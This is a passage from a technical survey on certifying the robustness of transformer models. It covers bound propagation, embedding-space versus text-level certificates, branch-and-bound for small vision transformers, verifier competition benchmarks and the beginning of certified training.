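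Shi and colleagues identify the same problem in their linear bounds, so their main models omit the division. On models with standard normalisation, the average $\ell_2$ radius on Yelp fell from 0.019 with one layer to 0.002 with two. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* reports that interval bounds after normalisation reached a width of about $10^{15}$ on a small pretrained BERT.

These huge bounds are unnecessary. The normalised coordinates (before the gain and bias) sum to zero, and their squares sum to at most the number of coordinates $d$. So none of them can exceed $\sqrt{d-1}$ in absolute value, or 1.73 in the example. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* adds this limit and the softmax's sum-to-one rule to its polynomial zonotopes. An ablation on the two-layer model gave these average output widths:

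| Constraints | $\varepsilon = 0.01$ | $\varepsilon = 0.05$ | $\varepsilon = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.10 | 196.7 | 4,481 |
| Sum-to-one only | 0.70 | 32.2 | 656 |
| Normalisation only | 1.10 | 7.7 | 8.3 |
| Both | 0.70 | 7.3 | 7.6 |

The sum-to-one rule helps at small radii, and the normalisation limit prevents the explosion at large ones. The paper uses this limit to prove that widths after normalisation stay bounded at any depth. But the limit holds for every possible input, so a bound that has reached it gives no information about the particular input being verified. In GPT-2 small, with $d = 768$ and a gain of 1, the limit only places a coordinate between −27.7 and 27.7. Bounded widths therefore don't imply that deep networks can still be certified.

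### Linearising the network once

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* mostly certifies a network's internal behaviour, not its output. For example, it tries to prove that a head's most-attended token stays the same when all the input vectors move within an $\ell_\infty$ ball. Softmax preserves the order of the scores, so bounding their differences is enough. In the first layer, if no normalisation comes before the attention, each difference is exactly a quadratic polynomial in the perturbation. The method also bounds the total attention weight on chosen tokens and the entropy of the weights, which measures how widely a head spreads its attention.

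Earlier interpretability work had identified two first-layer heads in GPT-2 small as attending to repeated words. At $\varepsilon = 0.0005$, bound propagation certified one head's top token on all 60 test prompts and the other's on only one. Looking at single inputs would not have revealed this difference.

The obvious approach for later layers is to propagate a polynomial zonotope through each layer in turn. The paper tests this on a synthetic four-layer transformer with four tokens of eight coordinates each. Each row below covers 40 combinations of input, head and position. Layers are numbered from zero, so layer 3 is the last.

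| $\varepsilon$ | Layer | Layer by layer | Linearised once | Stable under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 2 | 12.5% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| 0.005 | 3 | 0% | 85.0% | 80.0% |
| 0.01 | 2 | 0% | 82.5% | 90.0% |
| 0.01 | 3 | 0% | 72.5% | 75.0% |

The layer-by-layer method collapses because each layer adds independent error terms, which the next layer's query-key products then multiply together. The alternative treats all the layers before the target as one function $f$ and linearises it at the clean input $x_0$:

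$$f(x_0+\delta) = f(x_0) + J\delta + R(\delta).$$

Backpropagation computes the matrix of derivatives $J$, whose columns become the coefficients of a zonotope. All tokens share the zonotope's noise terms, and each token gets one more term to cover the remainder $R$. The number of terms no longer depends on depth. The computation took about 45 seconds for all inputs and layers, compared with 1,040 seconds for the layer-by-layer method.

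Whether this gives a certificate depends on the remainder. For output $i$, a valid bound is

$$|R_i(\delta)| \le \varepsilon \sup_z \|\nabla f_i(z) - \nabla f_i(x_0)\|_1,$$

where $z$ ranges over the whole ball. The paper does not compute this supremum. It takes the largest value at 30 sampled points, adds an allowance for curvature and multiplies by a safety factor of 1.5. The largest sampled value can never exceed the true supremum, so the estimate errs on the unsafe side unless the allowances make up the difference. In this model the ball has 32 dimensions and more than four billion corners.

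This problem appears in the results. In the second row of the table, the method certifies 34 of 40 cases, but the attack leaves only 32 stable. Since an attack produces a counterexample, at least two of the certificates must be false, unless the reported numbers are wrong. On GPT-2, the paper reports two false certificates with a safety factor of 1.5, in a test that also used samples to estimate how far the network's final hidden state can move. Raising the factor to 2 removed both errors, and attacks found no others in 450 tests on GPT-2 and the small BERT. The increase also lowered the certified share at $\varepsilon = 0.002$ from 54% to 40%. Choosing a safety factor for which the available attacks find no false certificates makes the estimate more credible but doesn't prove it correct.

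The paper's argument that the estimate is safe doesn't hold. It relies on the estimate being at most 1.33% of a closed-form bound that is always valid, but a number far below a valid upper bound can also be below the true error. The closed-form bound itself would be sound, but it is far too loose. At $\varepsilon = 0.005$ it is 1.15 for layer 1, 10.7 for layer 2 and 125 for layer 3, while a normalised coordinate in this model can't exceed 2.65 before the gain and bias.

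The first-layer results for GPT-2, which don't use the linearisation, also contain contradictions. At $\varepsilon = 0.005$, the method certifies a minimum weight on the chosen tokens in 85.4% of 480 cases, but only 44.8% survive the attack, so at least 195 certificates would be false. The certified entropy range (0.229) is also narrower than the range the attack reached (0.269), which is impossible for a sound bound. Either the columns measure different things or the implementation has an error.

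With the linearisation, the paper reports that the top token in layer 1 of GPT-2 small is stable in 47.9% of cases at $\varepsilon = 0.001$. The layer-by-layer method certifies none, and 78.1% survive the attack. For the whole network, the paper reports that the predicted next token stays the same for 98% of 50 inputs at $\varepsilon = 0.0005$, 92% at 0.001 and 40% at 0.002. These are useful estimates of robustness, but they are not certificates like the radii from CROWN-BaF or DeepT. Turning them into certificates would require a bound on how much the derivatives can change anywhere in the ball. Computing it means propagating bounds on the derivatives through the same layers, so the errors could accumulate again.

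## What does a certificate in embedding space say about language?

The certified radii in the previous sections are distances between vectors. Someone attacking a text classifier can usually only replace one word with another, not move a word's vector by 0.07. A vocabulary of 10,000 words gives only 10,000 points in a space that may have, for example, 256 dimensions. A ball around one of these points contains infinitely many vectors, and almost none of them belong to a word.

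### Words near the certified ball

A sound certificate guarantees that the ball contains no word that flips the label. In the vocabulary search by Shi and colleagues, the closest label-flipping word for the three-layer Yelp classifier was at an average $\ell_2$ distance of 1.090, about 15 times the certified radius of 0.072. At the most sensitive position of each sentence, the distance was 0.826 and the certified radius was 0.042. The gap was much smaller for the one-layer SST classifier, with a certified radius of 0.418 and a distance of 0.560 at the most sensitive position.

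These distances are only to words that flip the label, so a synonym that doesn't flip it could be closer. On the three-layer model, it would have to be very close to fit in the ball. In a table of 10,000 random vectors with 256 coordinates, a vector's nearest neighbour is only about 15% closer than the average vector. Training pulls some related words together, but most certified balls for the three-layer model probably contain no other word. On the one-layer SST model, some balls may contain a few other words.

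The shape of the ball matters too. On the one-layer Yelp model, the closest label-flipping word in the $\ell_1$ norm was 13.9 away, an average of about 0.05 per coordinate. The certified ball has a radius of 1.8, so it includes vectors that change one coordinate by 1.8 and leave the other 255 unchanged. Real words are unlikely to differ in this way, so the verifier also has to rule out inputs that no text produces.

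When only one word is substituted, the vocabulary search already shows exactly which words are safe, and the ball certificate adds nothing to that answer. With 10,000 words and 32 positions, the search takes 320,000 runs of a small network. If two words can change, each pair of positions has 100 million combinations. Certificates therefore become useful for text when several words can change at once.

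### Enclosing a list of synonyms

A verifier can replace the ball by a set built from actual words, such as the smallest box around the synonyms allowed at each position. Such a box contains every synonym, but also many vectors in between. Suppose the vectors of two synonyms are $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. The box around them is the whole unit square. The table shows two possible margins, both of which are 0.5 for either word:

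| Margin | Lowest on the line between the words | Lowest in the box |
|---|---|---|
| $1.5 - x_1 - x_2$ | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| $\lvert x_1 - x_2\rvert - 0.5$ | −0.5 | −0.5 |

In the first row, the box fails because of the corner $(1,1)$, which takes one coordinate from each word. A tighter set, the line segment between the two words, would give a certificate. In the second row, the segment fails too, because the network changes its answer at the midpoint. No sentence corresponds to that point, but any verifier that encloses the list of synonyms in a convex set has to include it.

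Linear bounds can use the tighter set at little cost. A linear function takes its minimum over all mixtures of some words at one of the words, so the verifier only has to evaluate it at each option. If the lower bound on the margin is $\sum_i w_i^\top x^{(i)} + b$, its minimum is

$$b + \sum_i \min_{v \in L_i} w_i^\top v,$$

where $L_i$ holds the vectors allowed at position $i$. For ten positions with five options each, this takes 50 dot products, compared with almost ten million separate sentences. But the bound remains valid for mixtures, so it can't be positive if any mixture flips the label. Ataei's exact method for listed substitutions avoids this problem, but only for a single attention head.

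Bonaert and colleagues, using DeepT, were the first to certify transformers on long sequences in which each word can be swapped for any of its synonyms. They describe the success rate as high and estimate that checking all the variants one by one would take 100 to 1,000 times as long.

This speed-up depends strongly on the choice of sentences. One more word with five options multiplies the enumeration time by five but gives the verifier only one more varying word to handle. The success rate therefore gives better evidence than the speed-up does that the enclosing sets are tight enough to be useful. Enumeration still has the advantage of always reaching a definite answer, whereas a certificate may fail because of a mixture or loose bounds.

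### What the balls are useful for

Some inputs are continuous. A soft prompt is a list of vectors that an optimiser adjusts directly and the model receives in place of words, so anyone who can submit one can reach every point in a ball. Models that accept images turn patches of pixels into vectors, and small changes to the pixels change the vectors only slightly. For images, a ball of pixel values describes the threat better than a ball around each vector, because not every combination of vectors comes from an image.

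For ordinary text, a certified radius can still serve as a relative measure of sensitivity. If the same verifier certifies larger radii on one model than on another of the same depth, the first model is probably less sensitive to changes in its word vectors. This comparison also requires the two models' word vectors to be on a common scale. Suppose a network multiplies its word vectors by ten before the first layer. Storing vectors ten times larger and dropping the multiplication leaves the network's answer to every text unchanged but makes every certified radius ten times larger.

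Within one model, radii can rank the words of a sentence by importance, as Ko and colleagues tried to do for a recurrent question classifier. Shi and colleagues tested this on a one-layer transformer. They divided each word's certified $\ell_2$ radius by the length of its vector and picked the words with the smallest and largest results in 100 SST sentences. SST includes human ratings of individual words from 0 (very negative) to 4 (very positive), so the distance of a word's rating from the neutral value of 2 served as its importance score. The average scores were:

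| Ranking by | Words ranked most important | Words ranked least important |
|---|---|---|
| Certified radius | 0.57 | 0.01 |
| Distance to the closest label-flipping word | 0.45 | 0.24 |
| Size of the gradient | 0.47 | 0.40 |

A good ranking scores high in the first column and low in the second, and the certified radius did best on both. In ten Yelp reviews, the words it ranked highest included "terrible", "slow" and "perfect", and most of the lowest were full stops. The gradient was much less consistent in whether it ranked "best", "perfect" and "decadent" among the most or least important words. For example, it ranked "decadent" as the least important word in its review.

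Part of the advantage may come from dividing the distances by vector length. In a linear model, the exact radius is the margin divided by the size of the gradient, so without that division the radius and the gradient would rank words identically. Shi and colleagues describe this division only for the distances, not for the gradient. A fairer baseline would multiply each gradient by the length of the word's vector. The test also used a one-layer model, where the bounds are fairly tight. In a deeper network, bounds that are looser at some positions than at others could change the ranking.

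### Edits that change the length or the meaning

A ball around each word vector covers only word substitutions, as the ARC-Tran paper points out. ARC and ARC-Tran also certify robustness to insertions and deletions, but only for LSTMs and one-layer transformers. A paraphrase can change almost every word and the length of the text. Even for substitutions, transformer verifiers had mostly covered changes to one or two words before Zhang and colleagues tested three or more with GaLileo.

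Randomised smoothing can certify robustness to edits of the text itself. It classifies many randomly altered copies of an input and takes a majority vote, so it needs no access to the network's internals. Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2024) adapted an earlier method based on random deletion to cover insertions, deletions and substitutions together. Suppose the method deletes each word with probability 0.9, and an adversary replaces one word. With probability 0.9, the method deletes the word at that position from both versions, leaving identical text, so the replacement can shift the vote by at most 0.1. Four edits can shift it by at most $1 - 0.9^4 \approx 0.34$, so a label with 85% of the vote in a two-class problem keeps its majority. However, the certificate applies to the voting classifier, not to the original network, and it has a small chance of being wrong because the method estimates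 the vote from samples.

Certificates for text also depend on the assumption that the allowed edits preserve the correct answer. Synonym lists don't guarantee this. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, give the example of replacing "good" with "best", which can change whether one sentence follows from another. A certificate that the label stays the same would then prove that the model is wrong on one of the two versions.

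### The embedding gap

Casadio and colleagues use "embedding gap" to mean the mismatch between a region of vectors and the meaning of the sentences it is supposed to represent. They measured it for two tasks in which a missed sentence could cause harm: recognising when a user asks whether they are talking to a robot, and recognising medical questions.

Their system uses a pretrained transformer to turn each sentence into a single vector. A small feed-forward network with 30 inputs and 128 hidden neurons then classifies the vector. The verifier checks only this small network, so the results concern the choice of regions and don't show that the transformer can be verified.

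For each region, they checked whether the verifier could prove that all of its vectors get the right label. They also generated new sentences by adding typos, deleting or repeating words, and making similar edits, then counted how many fell inside the regions. For the medical questions, the edits included rewrites by Polyjuice, a text generator based on GPT-2. In total, the edits produced 144,500 new sentences for the robot questions and 11,209 for the medical ones.

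They compared cubes of a fixed size with boxes drawn around a sentence and several edited versions of it. ERAN, one of the two verifiers, propagates bounds and is incomplete, while Marabou is a complete solver. For normally trained classifiers, the results were:

| Task and regions | Verified by ERAN | Verified by Marabou | New sentences inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot, cubes with ε = 0.005 | 88.7% | – | 1.95% |
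| Robot, cubes with ε = 0.05 | 0% | 1.8% | 38.5% |
| Robot, boxes around word edits | 1.8% | 11.7% | 47.7% |
| Medical, cubes with ε = 0.005 | 97.9% | – | 0.09% |
| Medical, cubes with ε = 0.05 | 5.0% | 38.0% | 28.5% |
| Medical, boxes around rewrites | 50.1% | 61.6% | 28.7% |

A very high share of the small cubes can be verified, but on the medical task they contain just 10 of the 11,209 new sentences. Larger cubes contain many more but are hard to verify. The boxes around edited sentences balance coverage and ease of verification better, because they are wide only in the directions in which the edits move the vector.

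The last column counts sentences in all regions, including those the verifier couldn't certify. If verified regions hold as many new sentences on average as the others, the word-edit boxes certify about 5.6% of the new robot questions and the small cubes 1.7%. On the medical task, the figures are about 18% and 0.09%. The true shares for the boxes are probably lower, since smaller boxes are easier to verify and tend to hold fewer sentences. Some of the new sentences also came from the same kinds of edits that define the boxes, which made the test easier for the boxes than paraphrases written by people would be.

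Training against attacks inside the boxes raised the share that Marabou verified to 45% for the robot questions and 82% for the medical ones. Changing the shape of the regions also helped. On the trained medical classifier, the verifier CORA certified 29% of the boxes but 56% of the zonotopes around the same sentences. The exact convex hull would be tighter still, but Casadio and colleagues consider it too computationally demanding to construct in 30 dimensions.

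A verified region that contains many sentences can also contain some that don't belong to the class it was verified for. In one published example, a user says they like chatting to humans and asks whether the system is human. A language model rephrased this as "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which is no longer a question about the system's identity. If this sentence's vector lies inside a region verified for the original label, the network is guaranteed to misclassify it. The verifier can't detect the error because it checks vectors against a label and has no information about what the sentences mean.

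### Certified robustness and security

In *Position*, Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue that certificates may currently provide "more security theater than actual security". Their argument covers certified defences in general, including those for images. A certificate shows that the prediction stays constant within some distance of the input, but not that it is correct. A classifier that always outputs the same label gets a certificate for every input, and an input that an attacker has already altered can have one too. They also warn that attackers can use published radii to rule out places to search, and that a certificate for one norm doesn't cover other changes, such as rotating an image.

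The objection about correctness applies mainly to deployed systems. On a labelled test set with two balanced classes, a constant classifier has a certified accuracy of just 50%. In deployment nobody knows the right label, and Cullen and colleagues are right that a certificate doesn't supply it.

An altered input with a flipped label can still have a certificate, but only for a radius smaller than the distance the attacker moved it. Suppose an attacker moves an input $x$ by at most $\varepsilon$ to $z$. If the verifier certifies the prediction at $z$ for a radius of $\varepsilon$, then $x$ lies in the certified ball and has the same label. A system that rejects every input without a certificate at $\varepsilon$ is therefore protected against flipped labels from any attacker who really is limited to $\varepsilon$.

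This defence fails for text because an attacker who replaces words has no reason to stay inside such a small ball. Certificates for synonym lists work better, as long as the lists are symmetric, so that the original sentence is among the allowed variants of the altered one. They then guarantee that an attacker who uses only listed synonyms cannot change the label, but they don't cover paraphrases.

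Cullen and colleagues suggest that only the absence of a certificate gives reliable and actionable information. This is doubtful for deeper transformers, where a certificate is often missing because the verifier's bounds are loose rather than because the model has a weakness.

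## What has been certified for small vision transformers?

A vision transformer uses the same encoder layers as a text classifier, but its tokens come from pixels instead of words. The network cuts an image into square patches, writes the pixel values of each patch as a vector, multiplies it by a learned matrix and adds a vector that marks the patch's position. For example, a colour photograph from the CIFAR-10 dataset has 32×32 pixels and 3,072 pixel values. Patches of 16×16 pixels turn it into 4 tokens, each made from 768 pixel values, and patches of 8×8 turn it into 16 tokens, each made from 192.

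*STR-Cert* treats the patches and the matrix together as a convolution, which is affine, and the position vectors are constants. A verifier can therefore carry a set of images into the first encoder layer without losing precision.

### Every token moves at once

The usual perturbation ball for images lets every pixel value change by up to $\varepsilon$ at the same time. Image files typically store each value as one of 256 brightness levels, which the network reads as numbers between 0 and 1. An $\varepsilon$ of 1/255 therefore allows a change of one level up or down, which nobody would notice. Unlike a ball around a word vector, this ball contains a huge number of real inputs. With three options for each of 3,072 values, it holds up to $3^{3072}$ images, or about $10^{1466}$, which is too many for a search to replace a certificate.

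The verifier starts with a harder problem for images than for text. In the first layer, altering one word makes only that word's attention score with itself a product of two varying vectors, whereas in an image the scores between all pairs of patches are such products because every patch can change. Small pixel changes also add up within a patch. If a token coordinate weights 768 pixel values by 0.02 or −0.02 each, it can move by about 0.06 in either direction at $\varepsilon = 1/255$.

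Vision transformers are easier to verify in one respect. Each patch has its own pixels, so in the first layer the query of one patch and the key of another vary independently. The planes that bound their product must allow every combination of the two factors, all of which can occur here.

### Splitting hard cases

When linear bounds fail to certify an image, a verifier can divide the problem. It picks a neuron whose value $v$ lies between $l$ and $u$, chooses a point $p$ in that range, and bounds the margin separately for $v \le p$ and $v \ge p$. It certifies the image if both bounds are positive and otherwise splits again. This method, called branch and bound, has long been standard for ReLU networks, where splitting a ReLU's input at zero makes the function exactly linear on both sides.

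*Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) presented GenBaB, which extends the method to other functions. An exponential is still curved after a split, but lines fit it better over a shorter range. On $[-0.5, 0.5]$ the chord lies up to 0.13 above the curve, and splitting at zero reduces this to at most 0.04. For a product with $x$ in $[1,3]$ and $y$ in $[-1,2]$, the planes are off by 1.5 at the centre, and halving the range of $y$ reduces this to 0.75. GenBaB splits the inputs of nonlinear operations rather than the operations themselves, so a single split of a key coordinate tightens its products with the queries of all the patches.

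The verifier also has to use the fact that $v \ge p$ in one of the two cases. If $h(x)$ is the margin and $\beta$ is any number that isn't negative, then in this case

$$h(x) \ge h(x) - \beta\,(v(x) - p).$$

Any lower bound on the right-hand side over the whole ball is thus also a lower bound on the margin for the case. Suppose $h = x + 0.5$ with $x$ in $[-1,1]$, and the case is $x \ge 0$. Without the extra term, the bound is −0.5. With $\beta = 1$, the right-hand side is 0.5 for every $x$, which is the true minimum of $h$ when $x \ge 0$. In general, the verifier searches for a good $\beta$ by gradient descent.

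To choose $p$, GenBaB builds a table in advance that stores, for each possible range, the point that leaves the smallest area between the upper and lower lines. This took about 12 minutes for a vision transformer and is done once per model. To choose the neuron, GenBaB estimates how much each split would raise the bound. When the backward pass reaches a neuron, it gives $h \ge Av + c$, and the verifier replaces $v$ with a previously saved linear function of the pixels. CROWN-BaF takes a similar shortcut through attention, which can loosen the certificate, but in GenBaB a poor estimate only leads to a less useful split.

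Shi and colleagues trained four small vision transformers on CIFAR-10 and tested them at $\varepsilon = 1/255$, with up to 300 seconds per image. They first removed the images that plain CROWN could already certify and those on which an attack succeeded. They kept at most 100 of the others for each model. The table shows how many of these each method certified:

| Layers, heads | Images tested | DeepT | Tuned bounds, no splits | ReLU splits only | GenBaB |
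|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 3 | 67 | 0 | 1 | 47 | 49 |
| 1, 6 | 92 | 1 | 3 | 70 | 72 |
| 2, 3 | 72 | 0 | 11 | 63 | 65 |
| 2, 6 | 69 | 1 | 7 | 55 | 56 |

Splitting raises the number of certified images from 22 to 242 of 300. But splitting ReLUs alone certifies 235, so the new part of the method, which handles attention, adds only seven. The ReLUs in the feed-forward layers may have caused most of the looseness in these models' bounds. It may also be that a ReLU split removes an error completely, while a split in attention only shrinks one. Either would help explain why branch and bound added so little in Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi's tests on small attention blocks, if those blocks had few or no ReLUs to split.

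DeepT's two certificates understate its performance, because the test contains only images on which CROWN had failed. We don't know how many of the easier images DeepT would have certified. Still, the result suggests that with one or two layers DeepT is rarely tighter than backward linear bounds, as Huang and colleagues had written. The result is not evidence about deeper networks, where DeepT's advantage over CROWN-BaF was largest.

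On 500 unfiltered MNIST digits at $\varepsilon = 0.02$, GenBaB also certified 450, 455 and 232 images for the three attention networks of Wei and colleagues, whose own bounds certified 406, 358 and 206. For the largest network, attacks failed on 482 images, so 250 of them remain undecided.

### The competition benchmark

Developers of verifiers have competed every year since 2020 in VNN-COMP, where the organisers run all the tools on rented machines of equal cost. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report eight participating teams in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, and Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report eleven in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

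One of the benchmarks consists of two vision transformers for CIFAR-10, proposed by the team behind α,β-CROWN, the verifier that includes GenBaB:

| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 2 | 3 |
| Heads | 3 | 3 |
| Patch size | 16×16 | 8×8 |
| Clean accuracy | 59.8% | 62.2% |

Both models have only about 70,000 parameters and use batch normalisation, which is affine after training, instead of layer normalisation. Each model has 100 test images, with $\varepsilon = 1/255$ and a time limit of 100 seconds per image. The team again left out images that a CROWN-like method certifies easily and images on which a strong attack succeeds.

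At least six of the thirteen tools in the 2026 competition entered this benchmark. α,β-CROWN came first across all benchmarks, followed by vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with the coding agent Claude Code, and PyRAT, which propagates zonotopes. Most of the benchmarks contain no attention, so the overall ranking is only a rough guide to how well these tools handle transformers. Scores on each benchmark are relative, so the best tool gets 100 points even if it solves only a few instances.

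The benchmark leaves out images where an attack finds a counterexample, which makes false certificates harder to detect. The organisers can only detect one if some tool finds a counterexample. A tool normally loses 150 points for a false certificate and gains 10 for a correct answer, but a faulty verifier that declared every image safe could get full marks on this benchmark. Ladner and colleagues reproduce the proposers' warning that it may not reveal unsound verifiers. Two other benchmarks in the competition are meant to catch them, but they contain only ReLU networks and don't test the rules for softmax or products. This seems a real gap, given the unsound formulas that have appeared in papers on attention.

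### Exact softmax bounds on images

Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi tested their exact softmax solver on even smaller models, without splitting. The simplest have one attention layer followed by a linear classifier. Their inputs are MNIST digits, 28×28 grey images divided into 16 patches of 7×7 pixels or 49 patches of 4×4. The other models are full encoder blocks with a residual connection, a feed-forward layer, four attention heads and 32 coordinates per token. They classify small grey pictures of clothes from Fashion-MNIST or grey versions of CIFAR-10 photographs.

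| Data and model | Share of | $\varepsilon$ | CROWN | With exact softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 0 and 1, 16 tokens | correct images | 0.02 | 73.8% | 91.6% |
| Digits 0 and 1, 16 tokens | correct images | 0.03 | 20.3% | 77.8% |
| Digits 0 and 1, 16 tokens | correct images | 0.05 | 0.2% | 26.0% |
| Digits 0 and 1, 49 tokens | correct images | 0.03 | 46.5% | 92.5% |
| All ten digits, 16 tokens | correct images | 0.02 | 3.3% | 12.9% |
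| All ten digits, 16 tokens | correct images | 0.03 | 0.1% | 1.2% |
| Fashion-MNIST, full block | all images | 0.01 | 45.6% | 48.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST, full block | all images | 0.02 | 5.6% | 14.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST, full block | all images | 0.03 | 0% | 5.8% |
| Grey CIFAR-10, full block | all images | 0.01 | 0.4% | 2.6% |

The solver helps most at intermediate values of $\varepsilon$, where CROWN begins to fail. When $\varepsilon$ is small, the score ranges are narrow and CROWN's softmax bounds are good enough. When it is large, the other parts of the bound are so loose that treating the softmax exactly certifies few additional images.

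The most striking result, the jump from 20.3% to 77.8%, is for telling a 0 from a 1, which is about the easiest task in image recognition. With all ten digits, both methods certify almost nothing at the same $\varepsilon$. The correct class must outscore nine others instead of one, and the model is less accurate to begin with (87.5% instead of 99.2%).

In the full blocks, the verifier also has to bound the feed-forward layer after the attention. It computes one bound with CROWN and one with the exact softmax, and keeps the better of the two for each rival class. On a similar block for MNIST, this took 1.13 seconds per image, compared with 0.11 for CROWN alone. Nearly all of that time was spent computing the bounds on scores, values and the feed-forward layer that the softmax solver needs, rather than running the solver.

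In one comparison, model size affected certified accuracy as much as the solver did. On Fashion-MNIST at $\varepsilon = 0.02$, a smaller block with half the width and two heads had a certified accuracy of 25.2%, compared with 14.0% for the larger block. The smaller block's clean accuracy was 67.2%, only 3.6 points lower.

### Reading words in photographs

The deepest vision transformers in this group recognize text, for example on street signs. *STR-Cert* certified a model with five layers and about 700,000 parameters, roughly ten times as many as the competition models. The model cuts a greyscale image of 20×100 pixels into 80 patches of 5×5 and predicts all the characters of a word in parallel. A prediction is certified only if every character up to the end-of-word marker stays the same.

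The verifier uses backward linear bounds with the sum-to-one rule for the softmax. Its layer normalisation only subtracts the mean, as in the text models of CROWN-BaF. The study took the first 200 correctly read images from each of six datasets and repeated the test with four and six layers. Averaged over the datasets, the certified shares were:

| Layers | $\varepsilon = 0.001$ | $\varepsilon = 0.003$ | $\varepsilon = 0.005$ | $\varepsilon = 0.01$ |
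|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 97.1% | 72.2% | 56.2% | 26.9% |
| 5 | 96.9% | 71.2% | 55.4% | 25.8% |
| 6 | 92.5% | 61.1% | 43.3% | 18.1% |

These are high rates for networks of this depth, although the smallest $\varepsilon$ is only a quarter of a brightness level if pixel values run from 0 to 1. Adding a fifth layer barely lowers the rates, but adding a sixth lowers the rate by 12 points at $\varepsilon = 0.005$. *STR-Cert* attributes the decline to errors that compound with depth, but if they compounded steadily, the rates should also have dropped noticeably between four and five layers. The models were trained separately, so some of the difference may come from training.

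The source of the images affected certification more than the model's depth did. With five layers and $\varepsilon = 0.005$, 74.5% of text images from digital graphics were certified, compared with 41.0% of pictures taken by someone moving while wearing Google Glass. Nearly all images that the model read with high confidence were certified, presumably because their margins were larger.

An attempt to certify rotated images failed. When an image turns, a pixel at the edge of a letter can go from black to white, so a box around all the rotated versions has to let many pixels take almost any value. Splitting the range of angles into small pieces would help, but the study could not certify any image this way in reasonable time.

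### What the percentages count

The certified shares of these methods can't be used to rank them, because they are percentages of different sets of images. Suppose a network classifies 600 of 1,000 test images correctly. An attack succeeds on 150 of them, plain CROWN certifies 300, and a stronger verifier certifies 120 of the remaining 150. The stronger verifier's result could then be reported as 80% of the images left after the attack and CROWN, as in the GenBaB tests, as 70% of the correctly classified images, or as a certified accuracy of 42% on all test images.

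The GenBaB transformer results and the competition use the first kind of figure. The MNIST patch models and the text readers use the second, and only the full blocks for Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 have a true certified accuracy. The perturbations also differ. An $\varepsilon$ of 0.03 is almost eight times 1/255, but it can be the easier test if the images are zeros and ones instead of photographs.

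### Convolutional networks and larger vision transformers

One comparison with convolutional networks is possible despite all this. For another benchmark in the 2026 competition, Ladner and colleagues list the certified accuracy of convolutional networks trained for verification. α,β-CROWN had up to 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 test images per network:

| Data | $\varepsilon$ | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
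|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% |
| TinyImageNet (200 classes) | 1/255 | 41.2% | 27.8% |

A certificate at 2/255 also covers 1/255, so the first network has a certified accuracy of at least 66.0% at 1/255. The two transformers in the competition could not match this even with perfect bounds, because certified accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy, which is only 59.8% and 62.2% for these models. The block for grey CIFAR-10 images has a clean accuracy of 34.6%, lower than the certified accuracy of the second network in the table at 8/255.

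At present, someone who needs a certified image classifier has no reason to choose a transformer. But convolutions may not be inherently easier to certify than attention. The transformers tested are tiny because verifiers can't handle larger ones, and they had much less training aimed at verification.

Other methods can certify larger vision transformers without propagating sets through the layers. A Lipschitz certificate uses a constant $L$ such that the margin changes by at most $L$ times the distance between two images. An image with margin $m$ then has a certified radius of $m/L$, which takes one run of the network to compute. However, $L$ has to hold everywhere, and standard attention has no finite $L$ over all possible inputs, so the architecture has to change. Randomised smoothing works with any network. For images, it takes the vote over copies with noisy pixels, rather than copies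 with deleted words as for text. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$ and a share $p > \tfrac12$ of the answers agree, the majority answer is stable within an $\ell_2$ radius of $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. For $\sigma = 0.25$ and $p = 0.9$, this radius is 0.32. As with text, the guarantee covers only the vote and has a small chance of being wrong. Both kinds of certificate usually concern $\ell_2$ balls, which are hard to compare with the balls used above. An $\ell_2$ ball that contains every change of 1/255 per pixel value needs a radius of 0.22 for a CIFAR-10 image, but 1.52 for a colour image of 224×224 pixels.

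## Can transformers be trained to be easier to certify?

Two networks can compute the same function and still get very different bounds from the same verifier, because the bounds depend on the weights. Certified training uses this by computing the bounds at every training step and adjusting the weights to improve them. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2018) showed that this works for image classifiers even with IBP, the loosest of the methods described so far. There is much less evidence for transformers, and most of it comes from single-layer networks.

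### Training on the worst margins

Ordinary training minimises the cross-entropy loss, which depends on the margins $m_i = y_c - y_i$ between the correct class $c$ and each rival class $i$:

$$L(m) = \log\Big(1 + \sum_{i\neq c} e^{-m_i}\Big).$$

A robust network should have a low loss everywhere in the perturbation ball, but finding the highest loss in the ball is as hard as exact verification. Adversarial training settles for the loss at an input $x_{\text{adv}}$ that an attack has found, which may be too low. Certified training instead replaces each margin by the verifier's lower bound $\underline m_i$, which can only make the loss too high:

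$$L(m(x_{\text{adv}})) \;\le\; \max_{x \in S_\varepsilon} L(m(x)) \;\le\; L(\underline m).$$

If $L(\underline m)$ is below $\log 2$, every $\underline m_i$ is positive and the training example has a certificate. The usual objective mixes this loss with the ordinary one,

$$(1-\kappa)\,L(m(x_0)) + \kappa\,L(\underline m),$$

and backpropagation can minimise it because every step of the bound computation is differentiable.

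A network with two hidden neurons is enough to see the effect. Let the input $x$ range over $[-0.5, 0.5]$ around a clean value of 0, and let

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(ax+2), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(bx+2), \qquad m = h_1 - h_2 + 1.$$

For the weights below, both ReLUs pass their inputs on unchanged, so $m = 1 + (a-b)x$. Its true minimum is $1 - 0.5|a-b|$, but IBP treats the two neurons as independent and gets a lower bound of $1 - 0.5(|a|+|b|)$.

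| $a, b$ | Margin | True minimum | IBP minimum | Certified loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 2 | $1+x$ | 0.5 | −1.5 | 1.70 |
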